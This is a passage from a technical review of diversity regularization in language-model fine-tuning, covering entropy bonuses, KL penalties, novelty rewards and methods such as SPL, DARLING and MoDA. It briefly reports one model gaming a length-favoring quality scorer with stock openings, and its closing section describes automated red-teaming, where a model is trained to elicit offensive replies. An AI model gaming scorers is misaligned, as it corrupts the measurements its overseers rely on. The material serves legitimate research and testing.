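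The bonus is also redundant if the developer may choose any reference model, because π_flat is then one of the choices, but this freedom would make almost anything redundant. *SAGE* (Lee, Kang and Hwang, 2026) multiplies the reference probabilities by a guide function q that favors less explored reasoning, and describes this as reshaping the anchor while leaving the reward alone. By the paper's own decomposition, the result equals the ordinary KL penalty plus an extra reward of β log q. Conversely, a developer can move any fixed bonus B into the reference model by setting q = e^(B/β).

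Usually the reference model is a fixed checkpoint and the developer can tune only β. The entropy bonus is then not redundant, unless the reference model assigns every output the same probability. Comparing only two outputs can make it look redundant. In the last row of the table, A is about 235 times as likely as C, and a KL penalty alone, with weight 0.22, would give the same odds. But no single KL weight would give both those odds and the 1.29-to-1 odds between A and B.

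Adding an entropy bonus to a KL penalty makes the policy earn less reward or move further from the reference model. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) arrives at the same kind of target by maximizing entropy under two constraints: at least as much reward as the KL-only target, and at most as much KL divergence. Only the KL-only target itself can satisfy both, because any other policy that did so would score at least as well on the KL objective, which has a single maximum.

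### How far the reference model flattens

Hong and colleagues trained their red-team model with β = 0.001 and λ = 0.01. The exponent is 0.001/0.011, or 1/11, which changes the odds between equally rewarded outputs as follows:

| Odds under the reference model | Target with the KL penalty alone | Target with both terms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
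| 1,000,000 to 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
| 10²² to 1 | 10²² to 1 | 100 to 1 |

The second row shows the result a developer hopes for. If the reference model would write one good test prompt a thousand times less often than another, the fine-tuned model writes it about half as often as the other.

The last row shows that the target can make gibberish too likely. A text of 22 tokens, each ten times less likely than in an ordinary sentence, is 10²² times less likely overall and may well be gibberish, but under the target it is only 100 times less likely.

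With or without the bonus, a single piece of gibberish would need a reward advantage of 0.001 · log(10²²), or 0.051, to become more likely than the sentence. The bonus causes trouble because there are so many such texts. With both terms, a hundred equally rewarded pieces of gibberish together match the sentence in probability, compared with 10²² under the KL penalty alone.

The entropy bonus for random text can even exceed the maximum reward. Suppose a policy writes 20 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. Its entropy is 20 · log 50,000, or about 216 nats, which gives a bonus of 2.16. If the reference model gives each random token an average log probability of −20, the KL penalty is only 0.18, and the policy scores 1.98 with no reward. A policy that writes 20 tokens of ordinary prose with 3 nats of entropy per token and always gets the maximum reward of 1 scores at most 1.60.

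These figures describe the ideal optimum, which a training run need not approach. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so at first it rarely samples gibberish that the optimizer could reinforce. Hong and colleagues saw a considerable drop in quality only with an entropy weight of 1.0, a hundred times their usual setting. For instruction-like prompts, they also penalized text that a classifier labeled as gibberish. With a combined weight of 0.011, a penalty of one point divides a text's probability by about 3 × 10³⁹, so a reliable classifier would remove the problem.

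Other training runs have come closer to the bad optimum. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a model wrote coherent solutions before reinforcement learning with a strong entropy bonus. Afterwards, it wrote largely meaningless strings of tokens, with high entropy at nearly every position. The paper suggests that each odd token makes the next one harder to predict, so longer texts are more likely to become incoherent.

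### Token entropy, sequence entropy and temperature

The target formula assumes that H(π) is the entropy of the distribution over whole outputs, called sequence-level entropy. Many training programs instead add up or average the entropies of the next-token distributions. The two are closely related. For a two-token output, the chain rule gives

H(both tokens) = H(first token) + average of H(second token, given the first)

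where the average runs over the first tokens that the policy produces. Longer outputs add one term per token. A developer can therefore estimate sequence entropy from token entropies, but the two can still push training in different directions.

Suppose a model begins with L or R. L has one good continuation and R has a hundred, and all 101 outputs earn the same reward. Maximizing sequence entropy gives each output a probability of 1/101, so the model begins with R 99% of the time. A bonus that acts on each next-token distribution separately makes L and R equally likely, because it doesn't count the variety that follows R. The single output that starts with L then has a probability of 50%, and each of the others 0.5%. Adding such an entropy term to the loss is common practice, and Galashov and colleagues describe it as an approximation of the full objective.

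Sequence entropy also tends to grow with length because every uncertain token adds to it, so an entropy bonus can reward longer responses. Dividing the entropy by the number of tokens removes that incentive but changes the objective again.

The term "sequence-level" can be misleading. *GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025) uses it for one of its methods because that method adjusts the reward of a whole output. The adjustment depends on the average token entropy along that output, which measures how uncertain the model was while writing it, not how many different texts the model would write.

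*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, concludes that entropy regularization works better at the token level than at the sequence level, because useful exploration happens at a small share of positions and a uniform bonus is wasted on the rest. This argument is about training efficiency and is consistent with the formula, which describes only the optimum under a sequence-level bonus.

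Sampling temperature, unlike the entropy bonus, changes how a trained model picks tokens without changing its weights. At temperature T, the sampler raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. The bonus has a similar effect, but on the probabilities of whole outputs rather than individual tokens. The KL-only target is proportional to π_ref · e^(R/β), and raising that to the power β/(β+λ) and rescaling gives the target with both terms. Adding an entropy bonus is therefore equivalent to sampling from the KL-only target at a sequence-level temperature of (β+λ)/β, which is 11 with the red-teaming weights.

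Samplers apply a temperature one token at a time, because applying it to whole outputs would require a sum over every possible text. If they could apply it to whole outputs, developers could leave out the entropy bonus and choose the temperature after training. In *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) call the token-level method myopic. They fine-tuned models to imitate whole-output temperature scaling and report better samples and a 10% gain in accuracy on a multiple-choice analogy task.

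The shortcut can even have the opposite of the intended effect. Mattei and Loureiro built a model that writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first token is 1 with probability 51%, and the second is then close to a coin toss. If the first token is 0, the second is almost certain. At a token-level temperature of 0.1, the model writes 1 first 60% of the time, and its sequence entropy is 1.077. Raising the temperature to 0.5 lowers the probability of writing 1 first to 52% and the entropy to 1.053. Raising a sequence-level temperature never lowers the entropy. Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether the effect matters in real language models.

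### Soft Preference Learning

A developer who has trained with a KL penalty can thus raise the sampling temperature for free, while an entropy bonus requires another training run. Slocum and colleagues tested whether the extra run is worthwhile. Soft Preference Learning (SPL) changes the DPO loss to

−log σ( α log[π(y₁)/π(y₂)] − β log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] )

where α equals β + λ in the notation used here. Setting α = β gives ordinary DPO. The ratio α/β is the sequence-level temperature, which Slocum and colleagues call the global temperature. They kept β at 0.1 and trained models with ratios from 1 to 11. The formula gives these targets for some of the ratios:

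| α/β | Entropy bonus λ | How often the target gives an answer that 80% of raters prefer | Reference odds of 1,000 to 1 become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 0 | 99.9999% | 1,000 to 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.02 | 99.999% | 316 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 99.9% | 32 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 97% | 5.6 to 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 78% | 1.9 to 1 |

The third column assumes two answers that are equally likely under the reference model. The target matches the raters' 80% when α = 1, a ratio of 10. The last row flattens the reference model as much as the red-teaming weights do, but it divides the reward by 1.1 instead of 0.011. Reward differences are therefore a hundred times smaller in the exponent, so the ratio alone doesn't determine how random the policy becomes.

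In the main comparison, Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences between chatbot replies. They compared SPL at its different ratios with DPO sampled at token-level temperatures from 1 to 1.5, using 16 replies to each of 500 prompts. They measured quality by win rate on a chatbot benchmark, the score of a separate reward model, and cross-entropy to the reference model. They measured diversity by embedding distance and by a judge model's ratings of logical disagreement and content variety.

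SPL had a better quality–diversity curve than DPO in all nine pairings of these measures. When DPO could also use min-p and two similar sampling rules, SPL stayed ahead in six of the nine. Three of the pairings measure quality by cross-entropy to the reference model, and they are weaker evidence because that cross-entropy is a term in the training objective. The six pairings that don't use cross-entropy include those with win rate, which neither method optimizes directly.

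The paper illustrates these curves with two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. The DPO model kept using the same name for the doctor. At a token-level temperature of 1.4, the names varied, but some stories broke down into fragments of code and non-words. SPL with a ratio of 2 gave similar variety with far fewer such errors.

More surprisingly, SPL never produced mostly nonsense, even at a ratio of 11, where its exact target should contain a great deal of gibberish. DPO's replies, by comparison, were nearly always incoherent at temperatures above 1.5. SPL probably stayed coherent because its loss compares only pairs of replies in the dataset, which are mostly readable. Training on those pairs would even out the probabilities of readable replies but do little to raise the probability of strings that appear in no pair. If so, SPL's coherence depends partly on not reaching its target,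 and a method that samples freely from the policy might be less coherent at the same ratio.

### Repeated attempts and calibration

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the variety helps with mathematics. They trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback, a large set of preferences about chat and reasoning, and sampled 128 solutions to each problem. The table gives the percentage of problems with at least one correct solution, for GSM8K and the harder MATH set.

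| Problems and attempts | DPO, T = 1 | DPO, T = 1.1 | DPO, T = 1.2 | SPL, α/β = 1.1 | SPL, α/β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K easy, 1 attempt | 34.2 | 26.4 | 15.6 | 24.3 | 21.9 |
| GSM8K medium, 128 attempts | 85.3 | 80.2 | 63.9 | 81.1 | 74.4 |
| GSM8K hard, 128 attempts | 48.8 | 54.1 | 21.7 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| MATH medium, 128 attempts | 69.1 | 62.7 | 46.9 | 62.0 | 67.0 |
| MATH hard, 128 attempts | 28.0 | 30.6 | 21.3 | 29.2 | 31.9 |

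More randomness helped only on hard problems with many attempts. With 128 attempts, raising the success rate per attempt from 0.5% to 1% raises the chance of solving a problem from 47% to 72%, while lowering it from 20% to 15% makes practically no difference. A more random policy can therefore benefit from small gains in accuracy on hard problems even if it loses some accuracy on easy ones. It also wastes fewer attempts on repeated solutions. Between 30% and 40% of DPO's 128 solutions were repeats, and SPL produced 17% more distinct solutions than DPO on GSM8K and 10% more on MATH.

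SPL's advantage over DPO at a higher temperature is less certain than its advantage over plain DPO. On hard problems, the better SPL setting beat the better raised temperature by 4.3 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH. However, each dataset supplied only 200 problems, which the researchers divided by difficulty, and a different SPL ratio did best on each dataset. When both methods used min-p sampling, DPO was ahead on hard GSM8K problems and SPL on hard MATH problems. A developer who already uses a good sampling rule may gain little from the entropy bonus on these tasks.

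The third test measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions it answers with 70% confidence. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, TruthfulQA and MMLU, DPO left the model worse calibrated than it was before preference training. With SPL, calibration improved as the ratio rose and eventually became better than the starting model's, with similar accuracy.

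This supports the claim that DPO's target is too sharp, but it doesn't show that an entropy bonus is the only remedy. Each answer was a single letter, so token-level and sequence-level temperature are the same, and raising the DPO model's temperature could also reduce its confidence. SPL ratios slightly above 1 also improved accuracy, which temperature cannot do because it never changes which letter is most likely.

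Quality eventually fell as the entropy weight rose. In the first row of the mathematics table, an added bonus of only 0.01 lowered first-attempt accuracy by ten points. Slocum and colleagues recommend a ratio between ordinary DPO and full proportional representation, and suggest that noise in the preference data may explain some of the decline in quality.

### Less entropy than the KL penalty implies

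If changing the balance can help, the best change may be to lower the entropy weight rather than raise it. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (Omura, Fujita and Kataoka, 2024) used the same modified loss as Slocum and colleagues but concentrated on entropy weights below the one implicit in the KL penalty, which amounts to a negative entropy bonus. Its α corresponds to the ratio α/β above. Setting α to 0.9 sharpens the reference model's distribution, so odds of 1,000 to 1 between equally rewarded outputs become about 2,150 to 1.

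They trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback with three random seeds per setting. The first four columns of results give average scores on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and instruction following, and the last gives the entropy of the outputs at temperature 1.

| Ratio | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 26.4 | 28.8 | 31.8 | 59.6 | 1.32 |
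| 0.95 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 32.4 | 60.2 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 32.3 | 60.9 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 31.9 | 59.9 | 0.98 |

Slightly less entropy improved every score. The gain on GSM8K is about as large as the variation between seeds, but the gain on HumanEval at 0.95 is much larger. The sharper models also tolerated higher sampling temperatures. On MMLU-Pro, Omura and colleagues found that a model trained with a lower ratio could produce more varied outputs than one trained with DPO at equal accuracy. A negative entropy bonus followed by a higher temperature can therefore give more usable diversity than no bonus at all, which suggests that training entropy and temperature are not interchangeable.

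The two studies conflict less than their recommendations suggest. Both found that extra entropy hurts when a model has few attempts at problems it can usually solve. Slocum and colleagues found gains on hard problems with many attempts, and Omura and colleagues found that a ratio of 1.1 did best on HumanEval with more than 100 attempts. On GSM8K, however, Omura and colleagues found that lower ratios generally did better even with many attempts. That result covers the whole benchmark, whereas SPL's gains were confined to the hardest GSM8K problems. Omura and colleagues also tuned the temperature, and DPO usually did best on GSM8K at 0.5. Slocum and colleagues reported no temperatures below 1 on these problems.

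Omura and colleagues suggest a way to choose between a ratio above 1 and a ratio below 1 using a single training run. A developer trains a model with ordinary DPO and then varies the sampling temperature on the task of interest. If a temperature below 1 improves the results, a ratio below 1 is worth trying, and if it makes them worse, a ratio above 1 may help. Because token-level temperature only approximates the effect of the entropy weight, the test can't replace a sweep over the weight.

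## Novelty rewards, and how they differ from entropy

A KL penalty and an entropy bonus depend only on the policy's current probabilities. A policy that has chosen among the same ten outputs for a thousand training steps gets the same entropy bonus on the last step as on the first. A novelty reward also depends on a record of other outputs, and is larger for an output unlike those in the record, so it falls as the policy repeats itself. The record may hold everything the policy has written during training, or only the other outputs in the current batch.

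### From counting visits to comparing texts

Novelty rewards come from older work in reinforcement learning, in which an agent explores something like a maze or a video game. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes two main approaches. Count-based methods record how often the agent has been in each situation and add a bonus that shrinks with the count n, for example w/√n. With w = 1, the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Prediction-based methods, often called curiosity-driven, train a second network to predict what the agent will encounter and use its error as the bonus. The error shrinks in familiar places, so these methods don't need visit counts. It never shrinks for pure noise, though, so an agent can get stuck watching something random.

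Counting doesn't transfer easily to text, because two long outputs are almost never identical and nearly every count would be 1. Dai and colleagues tried to solve this by giving similar outputs a shared count. They turned each chain of reasoning into an embedding and used random projections to assign it to one of a fixed number of cells. Most responses fell into the same or neighboring cells, so the counts did little to identify new reasoning. The usefulness of a novelty reward for a language model therefore depends on how well it measures similarity between outputs.

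### Novelty in wording and in meaning

Hong and colleagues use two measures. They keep the set X of all test prompts that their red-team model has written so far in training, and give each new prompt x the rewards

B_SelfBLEU(x) = −Σₙ SelfBLEU_X(x, n)

B_cos(x) = −Σ_{x′ in X} φ(x)·φ(x′) / (‖φ(x)‖² ‖φ(x′)‖²)

SelfBLEU measures how many of the new prompt's n-word sequences already occur in X, and φ is a sentence embedding. The second formula, as printed, equals the cosine similarity only when every embedding has length 1, and the sum grows without limit as X grows. Hong and colleagues say both rewards range from 0 to 1, like the toxicity score, which fits an average over X better than a sum. The examples below therefore use averages.

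Suppose X contains only "Name the worst city in Europe". The cosine similarities in this table are invented:

| New prompt | Two-word runs already in X | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Name the worst town in Europe | 3 of 5 | 0.95 |
| Name the worst job in Europe | 3 of 5 | 0.50 |
| Which European capital do you hate most | 0 of 6 | 0.80 |

The third prompt's wording is completely new, but its meaning is largely a restatement. The first two prompts are equally familiar in wording, although the job question is the newest in meaning. A policy has to change its subject as well as its phrasing to earn both rewards.

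The two rewards also fall at different speeds. Suppose X holds nine prompts, and the policy then repeatedly writes a tenth that is unrelated to them. The tenth prompt's average cosine similarity to X is 0 the first time, 0.10 the second, 0.18 the third and 0.53 the eleventh. SelfBLEU reaches its maximum the second time, because one exact copy in X is enough to match every run of words. The embedding reward therefore depends on how common a prompt has become, while the SelfBLEU reward depends mainly on whether the prompt's phrases have occurred at all.

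### A thousand paraphrases or ten ideas

Entropy and semantic novelty can rank the same policies in opposite orders. In the next table, each policy chooses each of its outputs with equal probability. Two paraphrases of one idea have a cosine similarity of 0.95, and two different ideas have a similarity of 0.1.

| Policy | Entropy (nats) | Average similarity of two outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 paraphrases of one idea | 6.9 | 0.95 |
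| 10 ideas, one wording each | 2.3 | 0.19 |
| 10 ideas, 100 paraphrases each | 6.9 | 0.19 |

An entropy bonus favors the first policy, but a semantic novelty reward favors the second by a wide margin. Hong and colleagues weight entropy at 0.01 and the cosine reward at 1.0. With those weights, the first policy gains 0.046 from its higher entropy and loses 0.76 from the similarity of its outputs.

Neither term can replace the other here, whatever its weight. The first and third policies have the same entropy, so the entropy bonus can't distinguish them, and the second and third have the same similarity, so the cosine reward can't distinguish those. The third policy scores well on both terms, so a developer who wants varied ideas in varied words might use them together.

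This separation comes from the similarity measure. If two outputs count as similar only when they are identical, two draws from the policy match with probability Σπ(y)², and a reward for avoiding matches averages 1 − Σπ(y)². That average is 0.999 for the thousand paraphrases and 0.9 for the ten ideas, so the reward ranks the paraphrases higher, as entropy does. A novelty reward with such a crude measure, applied within a batch, would be close to an entropy bonus.

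### A reward that moves during training

A reward that depends on past outputs changes as the policy learns from it, so the objective has no fixed target distribution. Suppose two unrelated ideas, A and B, have the same task reward and the same probability under the reference model. If 60% of the outputs so far were A and the rest were B, then A's cosine reward is −0.6 and B's is −0.4. With the KL and entropy weights from the red-teaming study, which add up to 0.011, the current target odds are e^(0.2/0.011), or about 80 million to 1, in favor of B.

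A policy that followed this target would write only B until B made up more than half of the record, and then switch to A. The record would stay evenly divided even though the policy was almost never diverse at any one time. Real optimizers take small steps, so the policy may settle near an even split instead. But once the record is even, A and B earn the same novelty reward, so a policy that writes only A loses no reward at first.

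Whether this matters depends on what the developer wants to keep. Hong and colleagues want a large collection of test prompts, so they measure diversity over all the prompts generated during training, 100,000 of them in one task. The benefit they report from novelty rewards is therefore in the diversity of those prompts, not of the final model. A developer who plans to deploy the final checkpoint has to measure the diversity of that checkpoint's outputs.

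Comparing outputs only within a batch removes most of the problem, because the average reward then depends only on the current policy and can have a fixed optimum. If several kinds of answer are equally good and the policy gives kind i probability pᵢ, a reward for differing from other samples averages 1 − Σpᵢ², which is highest when all kinds are equally likely. This reward stays at full strength throughout training.

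*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) tests both approaches on problems with checkable answers. It counts only final answers, which makes counting practical again because a mathematics problem may allow endless solutions in text but draw only a handful of different answers. If the policy has answered 12 a hundred times and 15 four times, a bonus of w/√n is 0.1w for 12 and 0.5w for 15. The historical version, based on the classical upper confidence bound rule, improved pass@k for every k. The batch version gave a better balance of accuracy and diversity at test time, as one would expect if only that version keeps rewarding variety in the current policy. Counting answers requires problems with few possible answers, and this approach doesn't distinguish between different solutions that reach the same answer.

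### What an average distance can miss

*ProteinZero* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what a batch-based diversity term prevents when a KL penalty is already present. Its protein-design model takes the three-dimensional shape of a protein's backbone and writes a sequence of amino acids that should fold into it. The reward combines the predicted accuracy of the fold with predicted stability. The KL penalty has a weight of 0.1. The diversity term has a weight of 0.05 and adds one minus the average cosine similarity between embeddings in the batch.

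Their first result is that the KL penalty alone rules out a policy that always gives one output. Suppose the policy moves a small probability ε to a second output that the reference model considers equally likely. The expected reward falls by at most ε times the reward gap, but the KL term improves by about βε(1 − log ε). As ε shrinks, −log ε grows without limit, so the gain eventually exceeds the loss. With β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 1, this happens when ε is below about 0.0001. The guarantee is weak, since the optimum in this case still gives the better output 99.995% of the time. Without the KL penalty, the diversity term rules out a single-output policy only when the reward gap is small, below 0.05 for two outputs with unrelated embeddings.

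The second result concerns the diversity term. When all embeddings have length 1, the average cosine similarity of two independent draws equals the squared length of the average embedding. The term therefore only pushes that average towards zero, and a policy can get there with very few outputs:

| Equally likely outputs | Squared length of the average embedding |
|---|---|
| One output | 1 |
| Two with unrelated embeddings | 0.5 |
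| Ten with mutually unrelated embeddings | 0.1 |
| Two with opposite embeddings | 0 |

The lowest value is best, so the term rewards two opposite outputs more than ten unrelated ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the term may not penalize collapse to a few symmetric modes. They also derive a lower bound on the policy's entropy from the diversity score, but this bound never exceeds log 2, so even a perfect score guarantees no more entropy than two equally likely outputs would have. Real texts and proteins may seldom have opposite embeddings, which would make the worst case rare.

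The theory also differs from the training procedure in that it holds the embeddings fixed and varies the probabilities of the outputs. In training, the embeddings come from the model, and the gradient of the diversity term flows through them. The model could therefore lower its loss by spreading out its embeddings of the same sequences, without writing different ones.

The experiments suggest that the model did write different sequences. Wang and colleagues measured the final diversity by comparing amino acids position by position, which is a different measure from the one they used in training. For proteins of up to 150 amino acids, the starting model had a success rate of 84.5% and a diversity of 0.281. Training with both the KL penalty and the diversity term raised these to 90.1% and 0.306. Without the diversity term, success was about the same (90.2%), but diversity fell to 0.268. Without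 the KL penalty, success dropped by nearly four points. The KL penalty therefore protected quality, but it did not preserve diversity without the diversity term.

Putting the same embedding diversity into the reward instead of the loss lowered success to 78.7%, which is worse than with no reinforcement learning. Rewarding differences between the raw sequences lowered it further, to 74.6%. A diversity reward changes each design's advantage, so it competes directly with fold accuracy and stability in determining the policy's updates. The drop in success may depend on how heavily diversity is weighted against them.

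### Capping the bonus

A model can most easily produce text unlike earlier text by writing nonsense. A string of random words shares almost no phrases with X, and adding noise to a good answer makes it more novel without improving it. Hong and colleagues warn that developers must tune the novelty weights to keep these rewards from dominating the objective, and that the right weights can vary with the model and task. Others have tried to build protection against nonsense into the reward itself.

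Dai and colleagues do this with a cap. Their method rewards an answer o of T tokens for surprising the policy that wrote it:

B(o) = −(1/T) log π(o)

r̃(o) = r(o) + ω · min(|r(o)|/κ, α·B(o))

where r is the reward for correctness and ω, κ and α are constants or schedules. They use κ = 3 and α = 1. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and ω is 1, the bonus can't exceed a third of a point:

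| Answer | Average surprise per token (nats) | Reward without the cap | Reward with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and familiar | 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Correct and unusual | 0.6 | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Wrong and confident | 0.1 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Wrong and close to gibberish | 3.0 | 2.00 | −0.67 |

Without the cap, gibberish would earn more than any correct answer here. The cap keeps the reward for every wrong answer negative, and confident mistakes receive the lowest rewards. Dai and colleagues prove that such a bonus makes unusual correct answers more likely relative to familiar ones, and confident mistakes less likely relative to hesitant ones.

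Although they call this bonus curiosity, it is closer to an entropy bonus than to a novelty reward. The average of −log π(o) over the policy's own outputs is its entropy, and B only divides each term by length. Dai and colleagues object that an entropy bonus is the same whichever token the model samples, so it can't single out a confident mistake. That is true of entropy computed from the whole next-token distribution, but Hong and colleagues write their entropy bonus as −log π of the sampled text, which varies from one output to the next. The cap is the clearer difference from an entropy bonus. B has no record of past outputs, so a policy that kept choosing among the same thousand paraphrases would continue to get the same bonus.

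This may explain why the bonus had to shrink on a schedule. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without a KL penalty, and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks:

| Schedule for the bonus | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2% |
| Constant | 48.2% |
| Linear decline | 48.7% |
| Cosine decline | 49.7% |
| High at first, then abruptly reduced | 50.6% |

A constant bonus did not improve results. With the best schedule, the share of AIME 2024 problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 41.9% to 48.5%. The competition has only 30 problems, so this is a difference of about two problems.

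Their second bonus does depend on past experience. In PPO, they replaced the value model's single output with several estimates, each trained on a different part of the data, and rewarded the policy for going where the estimates disagreed. In a simplified linear setting, this disagreement converges to a count-based bonus. The disagreement fell steadily during training without a schedule, as the policy returned to similar solutions. Sixteen estimates raised PPO's average from 46.5% to 48.6%, while two raised it only to 46.6%.

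### Multiplying novelty by quality

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a method that multiplies the task reward by a measure of a response's novelty within its group. This measure, called diversity, is the share of the other responses in the group that differ in meaning from the response, as judged by a trained classifier. In the paper's example, two of four jokes about programming use the double meaning of "bug", so those two each have a diversity of 2/3 and the other two each have 1.

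If all four jokes have a quality of 0.9, their rewards are 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. An original joke with a quality of 0.1 can earn no more than 0.1. If the two measures were added instead, with a weight of 3 on diversity, the bad original joke would score 3.1 and a good joke about bugs 2.9. Li and colleagues chose multiplication because the two rewards have different scales, and one can dominate a plain sum.

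Multiplying rewards by diversity can make training lower the probability of a correct method merely because it is common. Suppose eight responses are all correct and seven use the same method. Those seven each have a diversity of 1/7, and the eighth has a diversity of 1. The group average is 0.25, so each of the seven gets an advantage of −0.11. The formula also needs nonnegative rewards, since otherwise duplicating a bad answer would raise its score.

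Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 chat prompts. They measured quality by win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, and counted how many different answers the model gave to the open-ended questions in NoveltyBench.

| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | Different answers | Distinct four-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 | 92.8% |
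| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 96.0% |

GRPO removed more than half of the different answers, but the n-gram count barely changed. DARLING avoided this loss and also improved quality. However, NoveltyBench counts different answers with a classifier trained on the same human judgments as DARLING's classifier, so the benchmark's diversity score and DARLING's training reward measure nearly the same thing. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) later tested a different model, Qwen3-8B, and measured diversity by ordinary embedding distance instead. It still found that diversity rose from 0.132 in the untrained model to 0.185, with almost unchanged accuracy.

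In one of DARLING's sample prompts, the user asks for a single online store that sells leather wallets and says they don't want to hear the reasoning. Before training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered "Amazon" four times. After training, it suggested three different stores in four answers. The added variety was useful, but each answer included a long justification, which the user had asked not to hear.

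### Paying for novelty only above a threshold

*Forty Shades of Blue* combines a quality threshold with mode-conditioned training in a method called MoDA. During training, the system prompt assigns each of six responses a numbered role, such as "You are role 3", without describing the role. After training, the developer can use the roles to get varied answers or leave them out to get the model's ordinary behavior.

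MoDA's novelty reward is the distance from a response to its nearest neighbor among the other five. This detects collapse that an average misses. For example, if the six responses are three copies each of two opposite answers, their average pairwise cosine similarity is −0.2, which looks more diverse than the 0 of six unrelated answers. But each response has an identical copy, so its nearest-neighbor distance is zero and it gets no novelty reward.

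MoDA gives a response the novelty reward only if its quality score passes a threshold, which it sets for each prompt using five answers from the original model. The paper compares this gate with a weighted sum of quality and novelty. It measures accuracy as an average over seven general benchmarks, and diversity as the embedding distance between answers to open-ended questions.

| Reward used to train Qwen3-8B | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Embedding distance |
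|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Novelty only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Sum, novelty weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Sum, novelty weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Sum, novelty weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| Gated, novelty weight 100 (MoDA) | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

When the rewards were summed, a novelty weight of 1 gave a modest improvement, but a weight of 10 produced a model that could hardly answer a question when given a role. At 10, its diversity score was almost as high as that of training on novelty alone, and just as worthless. The gated version kept its accuracy even at ten times that weight. The gate clearly matters more than the size of the bonus, though a weight between 1 and 10 might have narrowed the gap between the summed and gated versions.

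The numbered roles seem to matter less. A version that gave every response the same role reached an embedding distance of 0.239 and an accuracy of 69.9% with that role, close to MoDA's results. In the paper's main comparison, which trained MoDA for longer, MoDA's distance on the same kind of question was 0.482, against 0.274 for the best competing method. In some settings, quality fell as diversity rose. With reasoning switched on, the distance on NoveltyBench rose from 0.258 to 0.800, while quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

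Even a gate depends on the model that scores quality. In MoDA, one base model, GLM-4-9B, learned to open its answers with phrases such as "As a model", which the quality scorer, known to favor long answers, did not penalize. Removing those openings raised GLM-4-9B's NoveltyBench quality score by about 20%. MoDA also needed a penalty for switching languages, because giving the same answer in another language can change its embedding enough for it to count as new. GLM-4-9B needed a much higher penalty.

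## Ablations in automated red-teaming

Before releasing a language model, developers look for inputs that make it produce harmful text, a practice known as red-teaming. Human testers can write these inputs, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers also train a second language model to do it. This red-team model writes a test prompt, the target model replies, and a classifier scores the reply for toxicity or some other fault. That score is the red-team model's reward, so the model can learn to repeat prompts that have already worked. Researchers have tried a KL penalty, an entropy bonus and novelty rewards to prevent this repetition.

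### Why one successful prompt is not enough

The reward scores each prompt separately, but developers care about the whole collection. Suppose a target model has ten faults. A red-team model that returns 1,000 successful prompts, all exposing the same fault, earns the maximum reward. The developers then fix that fault and release the model with the other nine. A hundred successful prompts spread over all ten faults would have been more useful.

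The prompts also have to read like something a person might write. A meaningless string of characters may make the target model fail but reveals little about the failures users will encounter. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for test prompts that were natural and varied as well as successful.

The target was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and the red-team model was the same size. The researchers first asked the red-team model for questions before any fine-tuning (zero-shot generation). They then fine-tuned it on the questions that had drawn offensive replies, and used the result as both the starting point and the reference model for reinforcement learning. In the training loss, the KL penalty had weight α and the reinforcement-learning term had weight 1 − α, so lowering α both weakened the penalty and strengthened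 the reward. The table includes questions written by paid human testers for comparison.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | SelfBLEU (lower is more varied) | Different three-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot generation | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
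| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Human testers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

With the heaviest KL penalty, reinforcement learning kept nearly all of the supervised model's variety and drew offensive replies more often. The next lighter penalty doubled the success rate but almost halved the number of distinct three-word sequences. With the lightest, α = 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the same word. This collapse followed a small change in the penalty's weight relative to the reinforcement-learning loss, α/(1 − α), which fell from 0.67 to 0.43 over the three settings.

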